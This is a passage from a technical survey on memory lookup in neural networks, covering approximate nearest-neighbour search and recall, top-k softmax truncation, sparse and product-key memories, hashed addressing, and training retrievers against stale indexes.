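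Gaining the last few points of recall can greatly increase search time. On 499,000 vectors, Kulkarni and colleagues got a recall@1 of 0.989 from HNSW at a median of 0.52 milliseconds per query, while exact search took 34 times as long.

An average recall can hide bad results on individual queries. Jääsaari and colleagues tuned their indexes to 90% average recall on a collection of scientific abstracts. On the 100 hardest queries, one of the fastest graph indexes found 81% of the neighbours, and one of the best clustering indexes found 73%. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (Loh and Lee, 2026) reports that when three indexes were tuned to an average recall of 0.99, between 5% and 19% of queries fell short of it at k = 100. The shortfall was far worse when the queries and keys had different distributions.

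Loh and Lee's alternative limits the chance of a shortfall in recall on each query separately. Their index randomly rotates the keys and stores a sketch of each one, with one bit per number. The error in the sketch follows a known distribution, so the search can rule out keys with a stated probability of being wrong, including keys in clusters it hasn't opened. Its search took 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to the same average recall.

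A missed neighbour may not always matter. Dimitropoulos argues that long vectors tend to have many keys at nearly the same distance from a query, so a search that misses one usually returns another just as good. If the two nearest keys are at distances 1.00 and 1.02 and the search returns keys at 1.00 and 1.03, its recall@2 is only 0.5, but the returned distances are on average within half a percent of the true ones. In image classification experiments, the share of returned neighbours with the right label barely changed as recall@100 fell from 1.0 to 0.4. Language models given retrieved text also answered about as well.

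This argument works when neighbours are interchangeable. When only one slot holds the answer, retrieving a nearby slot doesn't help, and a measure based on distances can miss the failure. In one collection of image vectors, Loh and Lee found that for 92% of queries the top 100 keys all lay within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest, so a search could miss the nearest key and still score almost perfectly on such a measure. In Chandar and colleagues' question-answering task, only one of 108,442 facts is correct for each question. Their network got 59.5% right with a full softmax. When an index narrowed the read to about a fifth of the facts, accuracy fell to 51.5% with clustering, 40.2% with hashing and 32.4% with a search tree. Some of that loss may come from training, since the networks also used the index while learning.

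### Inserting, deleting and rebuilding

To add a key, a clustering index compares it with the centres and appends it to one list, while HNSW searches the graph for the key's neighbours and links it to them. The build times above work out to about 3.5 milliseconds per key for HNSW and 0.06 for IVF-PQ. Deleting a key from a clustering index only requires marking it as gone. Taking a key out of a graph also removes links that searches use to reach other keys, so the graph needs repair.

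The larger problem is that an index is fitted to its initial keys, so recall can fall as the keys change. Loh and Lee built indexes on half of a collection of image vectors and tuned them to an average recall of 0.99. They then inserted 10% of the data and deleted the oldest 10% in each of five steps, without retuning. With a clustering index, 13.5% of queries fell short of 0.99 before these changes and 22.3% did afterwards. With HNSW, the share went from 11.1% to 16.7%. Even for Quake, an index designed for changing data that takes a recall target directly, the share rose from 7.9% to 17.5%.

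A similar problem arises inside a language model. Some systems speed up attention over a long context by clustering the prompt's keys and looking up only the best matches. As the model generates text, it adds keys that don't fit the old clusters, and *ParisKV* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the recall of earlier systems collapsed during long outputs. *ParisKV* scales the keys to equal length, rotates them randomly and assigns them to a fixed set of evenly spread directions instead of centres learned from data, so every new key has a centre nearby.

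The extra number that turns dot products into distances creates a similar but smaller problem. If a new key is longer than M, there is no valid number to append to it, so the designer must either choose M large enough to leave room for longer keys or recompute the extra number for every key.

Many systems keep new keys in a small separate segment, search it alongside the main index, and merge the two from time to time. Others split clusters that have grown too large, or rebuild the whole index. *As We May Search* (2026) describes a search tool for a user's own computer that builds a clustering index over a million documents in under two seconds and uses it to answer queries while an HNSW index builds in the background. Switching to HNSW cuts the median response time from 15 to 11 milliseconds and improves ranking quality by about 4%. Exact search took 41 milliseconds.

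Encoding the documents took much longer than building either index, so saving the document vectors cut the time needed to change the type of index from 47 minutes to 3. Changing the encoder always requires encoding the documents again.

### Always k items, chosen in one step

A lookup returns k items whether or not any of them is relevant, and nothing in the result shows when none is. For example, if the query to the four-slot memory is (−1, −2), the scores are −4, −2, −1 and 0, so a top-2 lookup returns slots 4 and 3, even though neither matches the query.

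A similarity threshold can reject poor matches, but it is hard to set. Kulkarni and colleagues studied semantic caches, which store past questions with a language model's answers and reuse an answer when a new question is close enough to an old one. At a cosine threshold of 0.55 with MiniLM, the cache found a match for 51–60% of questions in two collections. In a sample of those matches, a language model judged that only 2–4% could properly reuse the old answer. The threshold was deliberately loose to stress the caches, so a real system could do better. The effect of a given threshold also depends on the encoder. With gte-base, two random questions have an average similarity of about 0.7, so the same threshold accepted every question.

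Choosing k items is also a discrete step, so no gradient passes through it. The result changes abruptly when one slot displaces another from the top k, and an approximate index adds other abrupt changes. When a query moves across a cluster boundary, the index searches a different list, and a key can drop out of the results even though its score has barely changed.

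## Reads between the two: top-k softmax, product keys and computed addresses

A lookup can regain part of its gradient by passing the k slots it finds through a softmax. The choice of slots still gives training nothing to work with, but the output then depends smoothly on the scores of the chosen slots. This is the top-k softmax. With C for the set of the k highest-scoring slots, it returns

r_C = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / T) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

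where both sums run over C only. The hybrid read in the first section, which returned 11.19, was a top-2 softmax. Memorizing Transformers, a 2022 design, read a large cache of past keys in much the same way.

### The error from dropping slots

Suppose the full softmax gives the slots outside C a total weight of ε. The slots in C share the remaining 1 − ε in the same proportions as in the top-k softmax, because both start from the same scores. If r_D is the softmax average of the dropped slots alone, the full read is

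r = (1 − ε) r_C + ε r_D

and so the error from truncating is

r_C − r = ε (r_C − r_D)

In the four-slot memory with k = 2, the dropped slots have weights of 0.041 and 0.015, so ε is about 0.057. The kept slots average 11.19 and the dropped slots average 32.69. The kept average minus the dropped average, multiplied by ε, is −1.22, which equals the top-2 read of 11.19 minus the full read of 12.41.

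The error is small if the dropped slots have little weight, or if their weighted average value is close to that of the kept slots. If every dropped slot scores at least Δ below the best one, their total weight ε is at most (N − k) exp(−Δ / T). With a million slots and T = 1, Δ must be at least about 18.4 for this bound to guarantee that ε is under 1%.

A large error isn't always bad, because the formula measures the distance from the full read, which may itself be wrong. In the earlier example of attention dilution, where the four-slot memory gains 1,000 irrelevant slots, ε is 0.94, but the top-2 read is still 11.19. Truncation is harmful when the answer depends on many slots with small weights, for example when the network has to estimate an average.

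The gradient formula for attention still holds inside C, with the new weights. In the top-2 read, the derivatives with respect to the scores of slots 1 and 2 are −1.05 and 1.05, and those for slots 3 and 4 are zero. If slot 4 holds the right answer, training can't raise its score directly, so the slot can only enter the top two if the query moves towards it for some other reason.

The output still jumps when one slot displaces another, but by less than in a top-1 lookup. If slot 3's score rises past slot 2's score of 2, slot 3 replaces slot 2 and the read goes from 11.19 to 12.38. The jump equals the weight of the lowest-ranked kept slot times the difference between the old and new values, so a larger k usually makes it smaller.

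### Sparse Access Memory

Sparse Access Memory (Rae et al., 2016) is a Neural Turing Machine that keeps only the K largest weights in each read.

Sparse reads save little if every write still changes the whole memory, so the researchers made the writes sparse too. The write weights are

w_write = α (γ w_read + (1 − γ) u)

where w_read holds the weights of the previous read, and u is 1 for the slot that has gone longest without use and 0 for all others. The controller outputs α, which sets how strongly to write, and γ, which sets the balance between updating what it has just read and storing something new. The network wipes the least recently used slot before writing to it, and only adds to the others. With K = 4, each head changes at most five slots per step.

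Sparse writes also remove the need to save a copy of the memory at every step. The network changes a single memory in place and records only what each write altered. Backpropagation then undoes the writes in reverse order, so the memory is in the state each step needs. For 100 steps with 64,000 slots, this took 7.8 MiB, plus 53 MiB to set up the network, while the Neural Turing Machine needed 29 GiB.

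The network finds the K best slots with an approximate index, built from either search trees or locality-sensitive hashing. Every write updates both the memory and the index, and the network rebuilds the index from scratch after every N insertions because the trees can become unbalanced. No gradient passes through the index.

The sparse network's 7-millisecond training step mentioned earlier, compared with 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine, relied on search trees. Without that index, the sparse network had to scan all million slots, but it was still over 100 times as fast as the Neural Turing Machine. Nearly all of the time saved came from sparsity, probably because the network no longer had to write to a million slots and send gradients through them. The index made the step about 16 times faster again.

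Most slots get no gradient when reads are sparse, which could slow learning. Rae and colleagues tested this by comparing the sparse network with a dense version and a Neural Turing Machine on three tasks, using 30 random starts. The sparse network learned to copy sequences about as quickly as the dense ones and learned associative recall and sorting faster. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the dense version, so tuning doesn't explain the advantage.

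The 20 question-answering tasks from the memory network experiments gave a less favourable result. Over 15 runs, the average error was 11.5% for the sparse network and 8.7% for its dense version, against 26.6% for the Neural Turing Machine. The sparse and dense results each varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

The main benefit was room for a larger memory. In the next experiment, the researchers gave the dense networks 64 slots and the sparse ones 2 million, and both used about the same physical memory during training. They doubled the maximum difficulty of the task whenever the loss fell low enough. On associative recall, the sparse network reached sequences of over 4,000 steps, far beyond the dense networks. In a separate test, they trained it on sequences of up to 10,000 and tested it at 200,000, and it still did much better than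 guessing.

The method also works in other designs. A sparse Differentiable Neural Computer with about 2,000 slots ran about 440 times as fast as the original. The sparse version replaced the full link matrix with a table of at most eight links per slot.

### Exact and approximate truncation on the same task

Sparse Access Memory combined truncation with an approximate index, which makes it hard to tell how much each affected answer quality. Chandar and colleagues separated their effects on SimpleQuestions, the question-answering task from the previous section. Its facts come from the public database Freebase. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and the object is the answer. The network adds up the question's word vectors to make a query, then scores the query against a vector for each fact.

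| Read | Test accuracy | Average number of facts in the softmax during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 59.5% | 108,442 |
| Exact top-1,000 | 59.6% | 70,941 |
| Exact top-100 | 60.6% | 11,928 |
| Exact top-50 | 61.2% | 6,180 |
| Exact top-10 | 62.2% | 1,290 |
| Clustering | 51.5% | 20,006 |
| Hashing | 40.2% | 20,008 |
| Search tree | 32.4% | 21,108 |

The softmax covers more than k facts because the researchers trained on 128 questions at a time and let each question use the facts found for all the others.

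Exact top-10 beat the full softmax by 2.7 points, and the gain shrank steadily as k grew. The gain must come from training, because an exact search always includes the highest-scoring fact and so gives the same answer at test time as a full softmax over the same scores.

During training, the gradient pushes down the score of each wrong fact in proportion to its weight. A full softmax spreads much of this push over a huge number of facts that were never likely to score highest, whereas the top-k softmax applies all of it to the facts that the network is most likely to confuse with the right one.

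An approximate index causes problems in both training and testing. At test time, a fact that the index fails to return can't be the answer, however well it scores. In training, the index leaves out some of the highest-scoring wrong facts, so their scores aren't pushed down and the gradient is biased. Chandar and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by adding some randomly sampled clusters, favouring those that matched the query well. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.1%, still more than six points below the full softmax. Facts missed at test time probably account for a good part of that gap.

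The experiment was easier than most real uses of a memory in three ways. The researchers always added the correct fact to the candidates during training, which requires labels. Without labels, a search that missed the right slot would give the network no training signal to look there next time. They also kept the fact vectors fixed and trained only the word vectors, so the index never went out of date. They expected training the fact vectors too to improve the network's accuracy but make the index less precise. Finally, they left out the other facts in the database, although earlier work had used collections of 10 million or more.

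### Product keys

An index is hard to keep up to date when the keys change throughout training. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles et al., 2019) removes the index by giving the keys a structure that allows exact search with little computation.

For a memory of N slots, product keys come from two small codebooks, A and B, each with √N half-length vectors called sub-keys. Every pairing of a sub-key from A with one from B forms the key of one slot, so two codebooks of 1,024 sub-keys give about a million slots without the network ever writing out a million full keys. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), which presents a later design of the same kind, describes this as a grid in which the row and column together give the address of a value.

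To search, the network splits the query into halves q₁ and q₂. The score of the slot in row i and column j is

sᵢⱼ = q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ

so the network needs to compute only the scores of the sub-keys and then add them in pairs. Here is a memory with three sub-keys in each codebook, and so nine slots.

| | b₁ scores 2 | b₂ scores 1.5 | b₃ scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁ scores 3** | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
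| **a₂ scores 1** | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **a₃ scores 0** | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

For k = 2, the network takes the best two sub-keys from each codebook, which leaves the four slots in the top left corner, and picks the two with the highest scores, 5 and 4.5. This finds the true top k for any set of keys, because the top k slots always lie in the k × k corner. If a slot's row isn't among the best k rows, the k slots in the same column and those rows all score higher, so it can't be in the top k. The same argument applies to columns.

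With a million slots, a product-key search compares each half of the query with 1,024 sub-keys, which takes as much arithmetic as 1,024 full comparisons instead of a million. With k = 32, it keeps the 32 best sub-keys for each half and adds their scores in all 1,024 pairings. A softmax over the 32 highest sums then gives the weights for averaging the corresponding values.

Product quantisation, like product keys, cuts vectors into pieces, but it rounds keys that already exist, which makes the scores approximate. Product keys need no rounding because each key is built from a pair of sub-keys. However, the keys can't be arbitrary, since changing one sub-key changes the keys of all 1,024 slots that share it. Product keys therefore suit a memory whose keys the network learns, but not a collection of documents or a trained model's KV cache, where the keys already exist.

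Lample and colleagues put this memory in place of a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately after attention. They trained the models on 28 billion words of news. Adding one memory of 262,144 slots to a 12-layer transformer lowered its test perplexity from 17.7 to 15.6. A 24-layer transformer without a memory reached 16.0 and ran at about half the speed of the 12-layer model with the memory.

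They also compared product keys with ordinary, unstructured keys in a smaller 6-layer model.

| Slots | Perplexity, ordinary keys | Perplexity, product keys | Slots in use, ordinary keys | Slots in use, product keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 19.6% | 100% |
| 65,000 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 13.6% | 100% |
| 147,000 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 10.1% | 99.6% |
| 1 million | too slow to train | 18.0 | too slow to train | 80.3% |

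The product keys were more accurate than ordinary keys as well as faster, although both searches were exact. The likely reason is that the top-k softmax trains only the slots it selects. An ordinary key that no query selects gets no gradient, so most of the memory goes unused. A sub-key gets a gradient whenever the network selects any of the slots that share it, so training keeps updating whole rows and columns of the grid.

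Product keys reduce this waste but don't eliminate it. Without batch normalisation, a network with a million slots used only 25.8% of them and had a perplexity of 19.8, the same as a network with a well-used memory a quarter of the size. Batch normalisation, which rescales the queries to spread them out more evenly, raised the share to 80.3% and lowered the perplexity to 18.0.

### Memory layers with billions of parameters

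Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled product keys from a million slots to 64 million. They decided against approximate indexes because the keys change throughout training, so an index would need constant rebuilding. Their network shares one set of slots between three layers, which worked better than reading it from a single layer. Results were worse with six layers than with three, because each memory layer replaced a feed-forward layer.

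The tests used two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The models in all rows but the last start from the same 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several alternative versions and runs only some of them for each token. PEER, a relative of product-key memory, stores small pieces of a network layer in its slots.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
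|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, no memory | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The largest memory model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, despite training on half as many tokens with a tenth of the computation. But it has about 20 times as many parameters, so it saves computation by using far more storage. The benefit was mostly limited to facts. With an 8-billion-parameter base, a memory raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2, but one coding score rose by 1.8 points and another fell by 2.0.

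The memory layers do so little arithmetic that their speed depends on how fast the processor can fetch the values. The standard software used less than 400 GB per second of a chip's 3.35 TB per second memory bandwidth. Berges and colleagues wrote their own code, which reached 3 TB per second, but said memory layers still needed a lot of engineering before large-scale use.

### Product-key slots that change while the model runs

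These layers hold what the network learned in training. Zhoubian and colleagues call this offline memory, because it stays fixed when the model is in use, and contrast it with online memory, which the model updates as it runs. The Neural Turing Machine's memory and a KV cache are both online.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) updates a product-key memory as the model reads. For each token, the layer computes a query and a target value, and reads the 8 highest-scoring of 262,144 slots. After each chunk of text, it takes a gradient descent step on the slots' values so that similar queries later return something closer to the target. If one slot gets all of a query's weight, a single step can replace that slot's value with the target. Another step adjusts the sub-keys so that the model spreads its writes over more slots.

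Small models of about 112 million parameters were trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then tested on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each text contained five short codes, each with a six-digit number, and the model had to give one of the numbers. In models without full attention, accuracy often stayed below 10% after a single pass through the text. A second pass raised it above 50% in many cases, and further passes took it above 70%. Models that also had full attention learned to ignore the new memory almost entirely, and their perplexity barely improved. This suggests that the memory is useful mainly as a substitute for attention that needs less computation.

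### Computing the address from the query

A product-key read still searches, though only through two short lists. A network can skip the search by computing the slot's address directly. Engram, one of the offline stores in the survey by Zhoubian and colleagues, does this by hashing short runs of tokens, which ties each slot to an exact wording.

In *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), the network learns the addresses and fills the table as it reads. Each attention head computes a key code, a query code and a value for every token. The signs of the numbers in a code give the address. For example, the code (0.9, −0.4, 0.7) has the signs plus, minus, plus, which give the bits 101, binary for 5, so it points to cell 5. To write, the head adds the value to the cell that the key code points to. To read, it returns the average of the values in the cell that the query code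 points to, or zero if the cell is empty.

Locality-sensitive hashing uses signs in the same way, but it relies on several tables with random directions and then scores the keys it finds. Here the network learns the directions, and each head reads from one table without scoring any keys. If the query's code differs from the key's in even one sign, the head reads the wrong cell, however close the two vectors are.

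Signs have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth version of the read. The size of each number in a code sets how certain its bit is, and the weight on a stored value is the probability that all the bits of the two codes agree:

κ = Πᵢ (1 + tanh(qᵢ) tanh(kᵢ)) / 2

Here q and k are the query and key codes, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. For codes of three numbers that all have magnitude 2, the weight is 0.90 if every sign matches and 0.03 if one differs. With magnitude 0.5, the weights are 0.22 and 0.14, which barely separate the two cases.

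The smooth read divides the weighted sum of the values by the total weight, as attention does, but it never divides by less than a fixed minimum. If no key matches, the total weight is tiny and the result is close to zero. A softmax would return an average of irrelevant values, because its weights still sum to one.

As the numbers in the codes grow, the weights approach 1 and 0, and the smooth read becomes the table read. Dennis and colleagues add a penalty on uncertain bits to make this happen, but only after the network has learned to find the right values. When they applied it from the start, the codes settled on arbitrary cells, no gradient remained to move them, and accuracy stayed at chance.

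In a synthetic recall task, one-layer models read a list of word pairs, then 64 distracting words, and then had to give the partner of a word from the list. Softmax attention and the table read both got every answer right, from 8 pairs up to 512. Accuracy with linear attention, which adds all the pairs into one matrix of fixed size, fell to 34% at 512 pairs.

At that size, softmax attention took 2,137,344 operations per token generated and the table read took 1,694, regardless of text length. These counts cover only the memory read. The rest of the model takes the same amount of computation in both cases, so the proportional reduction for a whole model is much smaller.

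The table uses more memory than a softmax cache on short texts. With 12-bit codes, each of the 22 heads has 4,096 cells of 32 numbers, or about 2.9 million numbers in total, while a softmax cache for the same 1,104 tokens holds about 1.1 million. The cache grows with the text, though, and would become larger than the 12-bit table after about 3,000 tokens. Each extra bit doubles the size of the table, so a single head with 24-bit codes would need 2.1 GB.

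Training is slower too, because the smooth read still compares every query with every earlier key. A training step on a short text took 17.9 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 milliseconds for softmax attention.

Performance also depended heavily on how the bits were divided between heads. With 24 bits and 64 pairs, eight heads of 3 bits got 91% with the smooth read but only 49% after the switch to the table, because the codes hadn't fully settled on single cells. Combining two heads of 9 bits with six of 1 bit got 100% with both reads. A single head of 24 bits never learned the task.

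The recall task is a favourable test because each position's input vector already combined the current word with the one before it, so a one-layer model didn't need to work out which words belonged together. Dennis and colleagues also left out DeltaNet, an improved form of linear attention that can overwrite old values, and called it the most important missing comparison.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) applies a similar method to ordinary text, a harder test. It also turns queries and keys into signs, but uses 64 bits and returns only the most recent value whose key matches exactly. A table with 2⁶⁴ cells would be too large to store, so each head keeps a dictionary in main memory that holds only the keys that have occurred. When a key repeats, its new value overwrites the old one. After 16,000 tokens, the largest trained model's dictionaries held an average of about 1,700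 entries per head.

On synthetic recall this worked as well as it did for Dennis and colleagues. A small model trained only on lists of 8 pairs recalled almost perfectly from lists of 4,096. Brösamle then trained language models of up to 834 million parameters on web text. From 77 million parameters upwards, they predicted text only about as well as softmax transformers with 55–57% as many parameters. They were also worse than softmax transformers at finding a number hidden in a long text, but did better at long distances than a gated form of DeltaNet.

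Much of the shortfall probably comes from the training method. In the 77-million-parameter model, a smooth version of the read without sign codes predicted text slightly better than softmax attention, so preferring recent matches wasn't the problem. In the largest model, about 10% of the heads never found a match. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text improved its predictions but made it worse at recalling rare phrases from earlier in a document.

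## How the reader is trained when the store is too large for gradients

Training is harder when the keys come from an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors. An external store may hold millions of passages, so recomputing every key and sending gradients back through all of them at every training step would take far too much computation. Training has to use keys that the encoder computed earlier and an index over them, which causes three problems.

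As with any top-k softmax, a slot gets no gradient unless the lookup returns it. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, point out that this matters more as the store grows, because there are more possible sets to search. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 slots from 1,000.

The index gets no gradient either, because a separate procedure such as k-means builds it.

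Stored keys also go stale as training changes the encoder. Suppose the encoder gives document A the key (1, 0), document B the key (0.6, 0.8), and a question about A the query (1, 0). A scores 1 and B scores 0.6, so the lookup returns A. Training then changes the encoder so that every vector it produces is rotated by about 53°, which moves the query to (0.6, 0.8). Until the stored keys are recomputed, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1, so the lookup returns B.

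| Document | Stored key | Key from the current encoder | Score with stored key | Score with current key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 1 | 0.6 |

The new encoder is as good as the old one, but the lookup now returns B because the query comes from the new encoder and the keys come from the old one. A single training step changes the vectors far less than this, but the changes add up over thousands of steps.

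### Supervising the lookup with known answers

If the training data identifies the correct slot, training can raise that slot's score directly, even if the lookup missed it. This is why Chandar and colleagues always added the correct fact to the candidates.

In *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained the reader without labelling slots, using a memory that the network keeps writing to. Each slot's value is the correct answer to an earlier training example, such as a class label or an output word. Any slot whose value matches the correct answer to the current example counts as right.

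The lookup finds the 256 keys closest to the query q and returns the value of the closest one. Let K₊ be the closest key with the right value and K₋ the closest with a wrong value. All the vectors have length 1. The memory loss is

loss = max(0, q · K₋ − q · K₊ + 0.1)

If the wrong key scores 0.90 and the right one 0.85, the loss is 0.15, and training moves the query towards the right key and away from the wrong one. If the wrong key scores 0.80 and the right one 0.95, the loss is zero because the right key leads by more than 0.1. When none of the 256 slots has the right value, the loss uses another slot that does, so a failed lookup still produces a useful gradient.

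After each example, the network updates the memory. If the closest slot held the right value, the network averages that slot's key with the query, rescales the result to length 1 and resets the slot's age to zero. If the value was wrong, the network overwrites one of the oldest slots with the query and the correct answer. Every other slot then gets one step older. These updates should also limit staleness, since keys in regular use keep moving towards the encoder's current output and unused ones are eventually overwritten.

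Kaiser and colleagues tested the memory on a task that requires remembering rare examples. Each input was a string of As and Bs with a seven-digit number somewhere inside it. The network had to copy the letters and replace the number according to a fixed random table of about 16,000 entries. With 40,000 training examples, each entry came up only two or three times. A recurrent convolutional network got 12.2% of the test strings completely right. With a memory of half a million slots, it got 71.3%.

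This method needs no extra labels because the stored value is the answer. In a store of documents, the answer may appear in many passages that don't support it, so someone usually has to mark the relevant ones.

### Freezing the encoder and the store

The simplest way to prevent staleness is to encode the documents and build the index once, and leave both unchanged. Training then updates only the query encoder and the network that reads the retrieved documents, which is how Lewis and colleagues trained their model. kNN-LM, which adds a datastore to an already trained language model, also keeps the store fixed.

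Freezing the keys takes the least computation of all the remedies, but they can't improve. If the encoder gave two very different passages nearly the same vector, no query can separate them reliably.

The query encoder still needs a training signal. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) gets one by trial and error. For each training question, the method draws several random variations of the query vector, searches the frozen index with each, and rewards each according to the quality of the results, the final answer or both. Training moves the encoder towards the variations that earned more reward than the average of the others, while a penalty keeps each query close to where the original encoder put it. No gradient has to pass through the search, but each question takes several searches instead of one.

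*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) compares two ways of training a retriever for questions that take several searches. It freezes the document vectors partly because re-encoding the documents would also have changed which wrong passages the retriever trained against, and any gain might have come from that.

*DEPT* (2026) trains the whole encoder but keeps the document vectors close to their cached versions, so that the old index still works with the new queries.

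### Caching keys from earlier steps

A transformer already computes keys and values for every token it trains on. In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) saved these so that later training steps could search them.

The model trained on each document in chunks of 512 tokens, in order, one chunk per step. After each step, one layer, usually the ninth of 12, added the chunk's keys and values to an external memory. Each document had its own memory, which the system emptied when the document ended. When a memory was full, new entries replaced the oldest ones.

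For each token, every attention head in that layer searched its memory for the 32 keys with the highest dot products. The search was approximate, with a recall of about 90%. A softmax over those 32 slots gave a memory read r_m, and ordinary attention over the recent text gave a local read r_c. The head combined them with a gate g between 0 and 1:

r = g r_m + (1 − g) r_c

The gate is a single learned number per head, the same for every token. Most heads ended up reading almost entirely from the memory.

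No gradient passes into the memory, because that would mean recomputing every stored key with the current weights. The stored keys therefore become outdated as the weights change. With 512 tokens per step, a full memory of 8,192 slots holds keys from the last 16 training steps, and one of 262,144 slots holds keys from the last 512. To reduce the effect of outdated keys, Wu and colleagues scaled all queries and keys to a standard length. An old key may still point in an outdated direction, but changes in the length of the encoder's vectors no longer affect its score.

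They measured the results by perplexity, which is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each correct next token:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/15 has a perplexity of 15. This table shows the results for a 12-layer model, with a context of 512 tokens except in the last row. C4 is a collection of web pages, and Wu and colleagues used only those with at least 4,096 tokens.

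| Memory slots | C4 | Books | Maths papers | Code | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.20 | 13.71 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 1,536 | 14.97 | 12.50 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| 8,192 | 14.42 | 12.29 | 2.49 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| None, with a context of 2,048 tokens | 14.81 | 12.37 | 2.69 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

A 1,536-slot memory in one layer, with no gradients flowing into it, did about as well as extending the context by 1,536 tokens in every layer with full gradients. The missing gradients therefore seem to matter little when all the slots come from the same document.

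The gains came mostly from rare words, such as names, citations and functions that last appeared too far back for the local context. In formal proofs, Wu and colleagues checked ten cases where the model had to predict a lemma's name. In eight, the model had looked up the lemma's body.

Less accurate approximations of the nearest-neighbour search did not noticeably hurt the model, and raising k from 32 to 256 lowered perplexity on maths papers by only 0.01. Computation was a bigger constraint than search quality. For a model with about 200 million parameters, a training step took 0.2 seconds without a memory, 0.25 seconds with 8,000 slots and 0.6 seconds with 65,000.

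Training from scratch with a very large memory sometimes gave worse results than starting with a small one. Wu and colleagues suspected staleness, since the encoder's output shifts a lot early in training. To avoid this, they trained for 500,000 steps with 8,192 slots, then for another 20,000 with 262,000. On maths papers this lowered perplexity from 2.37 to 2.26. The 2.37 is lower than the 2.49 in the table because these models also kept the previous chunk's keys in every layer. Few of the papers are long enough to fill such a memory, so the experiment can't show whether an even larger one would help.

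### Rebuilding the index at intervals

Encodings saved from recent training steps can't cover a large store of documents, since most of the documents won't have come up recently. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) instead re-encoded every document at regular intervals. Their model learned to fill in missing words using passages from a store of 13 million, taken from Wikipedia.

Two jobs ran in parallel. The trainer updated the weights and periodically sent a copy to an index builder, which re-encoded all the passages and built a new index. A new index arrived about every 500 steps. Between refreshes, the trainer used the old index only to choose the top passages, then recomputed their vectors and scores with the current weights. An outdated index could therefore make the lookup choose the wrong passages, but it didn't distort the gradient for the ones it chose.

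The gradient rewards passages that help more than average. Let p(z) be the probability that the top-k softmax gives to passage z, p(y | z) the probability of the correct word when the model reads that passage, and p(y) the average of p(y | z) weighted by p(z). Training changes the score of z in proportion to

r(z) = (p(y | z) / p(y) − 1) × p(z)

Suppose the lookup returns two passages with p(z) of 0.7 and 0.3, and the correct word has a probability of 0.1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Then p(y) is 0.25, and r is −0.42 for the first passage and +0.42 for the second. Training therefore raises the retriever's score for the second passage, although nobody marked it as relevant.

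Training the reader and retriever together only works if the retriever is already fairly good. If it returns unrelated passages at first, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful gradient. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever to find the passage that a given sentence came from, an easier task with known answers.

Training also suffered when the index was refreshed less often. With an index 30 times as stale, the share of questions answered correctly after fine-tuning fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, and the share for which the top five passages contained the answer fell from 38.5% to 15.1%. A baseline that skipped this training got 31.3% and 13.9% on the same measures, so training with a very stale index barely improved the retriever and made the final answers worse than skipping it.

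Frequent refreshes take a lot of computation. REALM trained for 200,000 steps, which required about 400 refreshes and 5 billion passage encodings. Guu and colleagues used 16 processors for encoding alongside 64 for training. They froze the passage vectors during fine-tuning, so they didn't refresh the index then. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) names re-encoding and re-indexing as the two main engineering obstacles to training a retriever together with its store, since training can't stop for hours for each refresh.

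*REPLUG* (2023) rebuilds its index in the same way but does not train the language model. For each retrieved passage, it measures the probability that the language model assigns to the true continuation of a text when the passage is placed before that text. It trains the retriever to give higher scores to the passages that make the continuation more likely. This requires only the language model's output probabilities, so it works even with a model whose weights are private.

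Refreshing reduces staleness but doesn't remove it. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the remaining staleness limits the retriever's training. Its method first searches an index of the words in each document, which doesn't depend on the network's weights and so can't go stale. It then encodes the documents it found with the current weights and ranks them again. The first search will probably miss any document that shares no words with the query.

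### Training against distractors

Each memory in Memorizing Transformers covers a single document, so the model never learns to ignore text from other documents. In *Focused Transformer*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) tested how well a standard transformer layer does this by giving it d chunks of text, only one of which came from the document it was reading. The relevant chunk got about 1/d of the attention, the share it would get if the layer ignored relevance, which is less than 2% with 64 chunks. They call this form of attention dilution the distraction issue.

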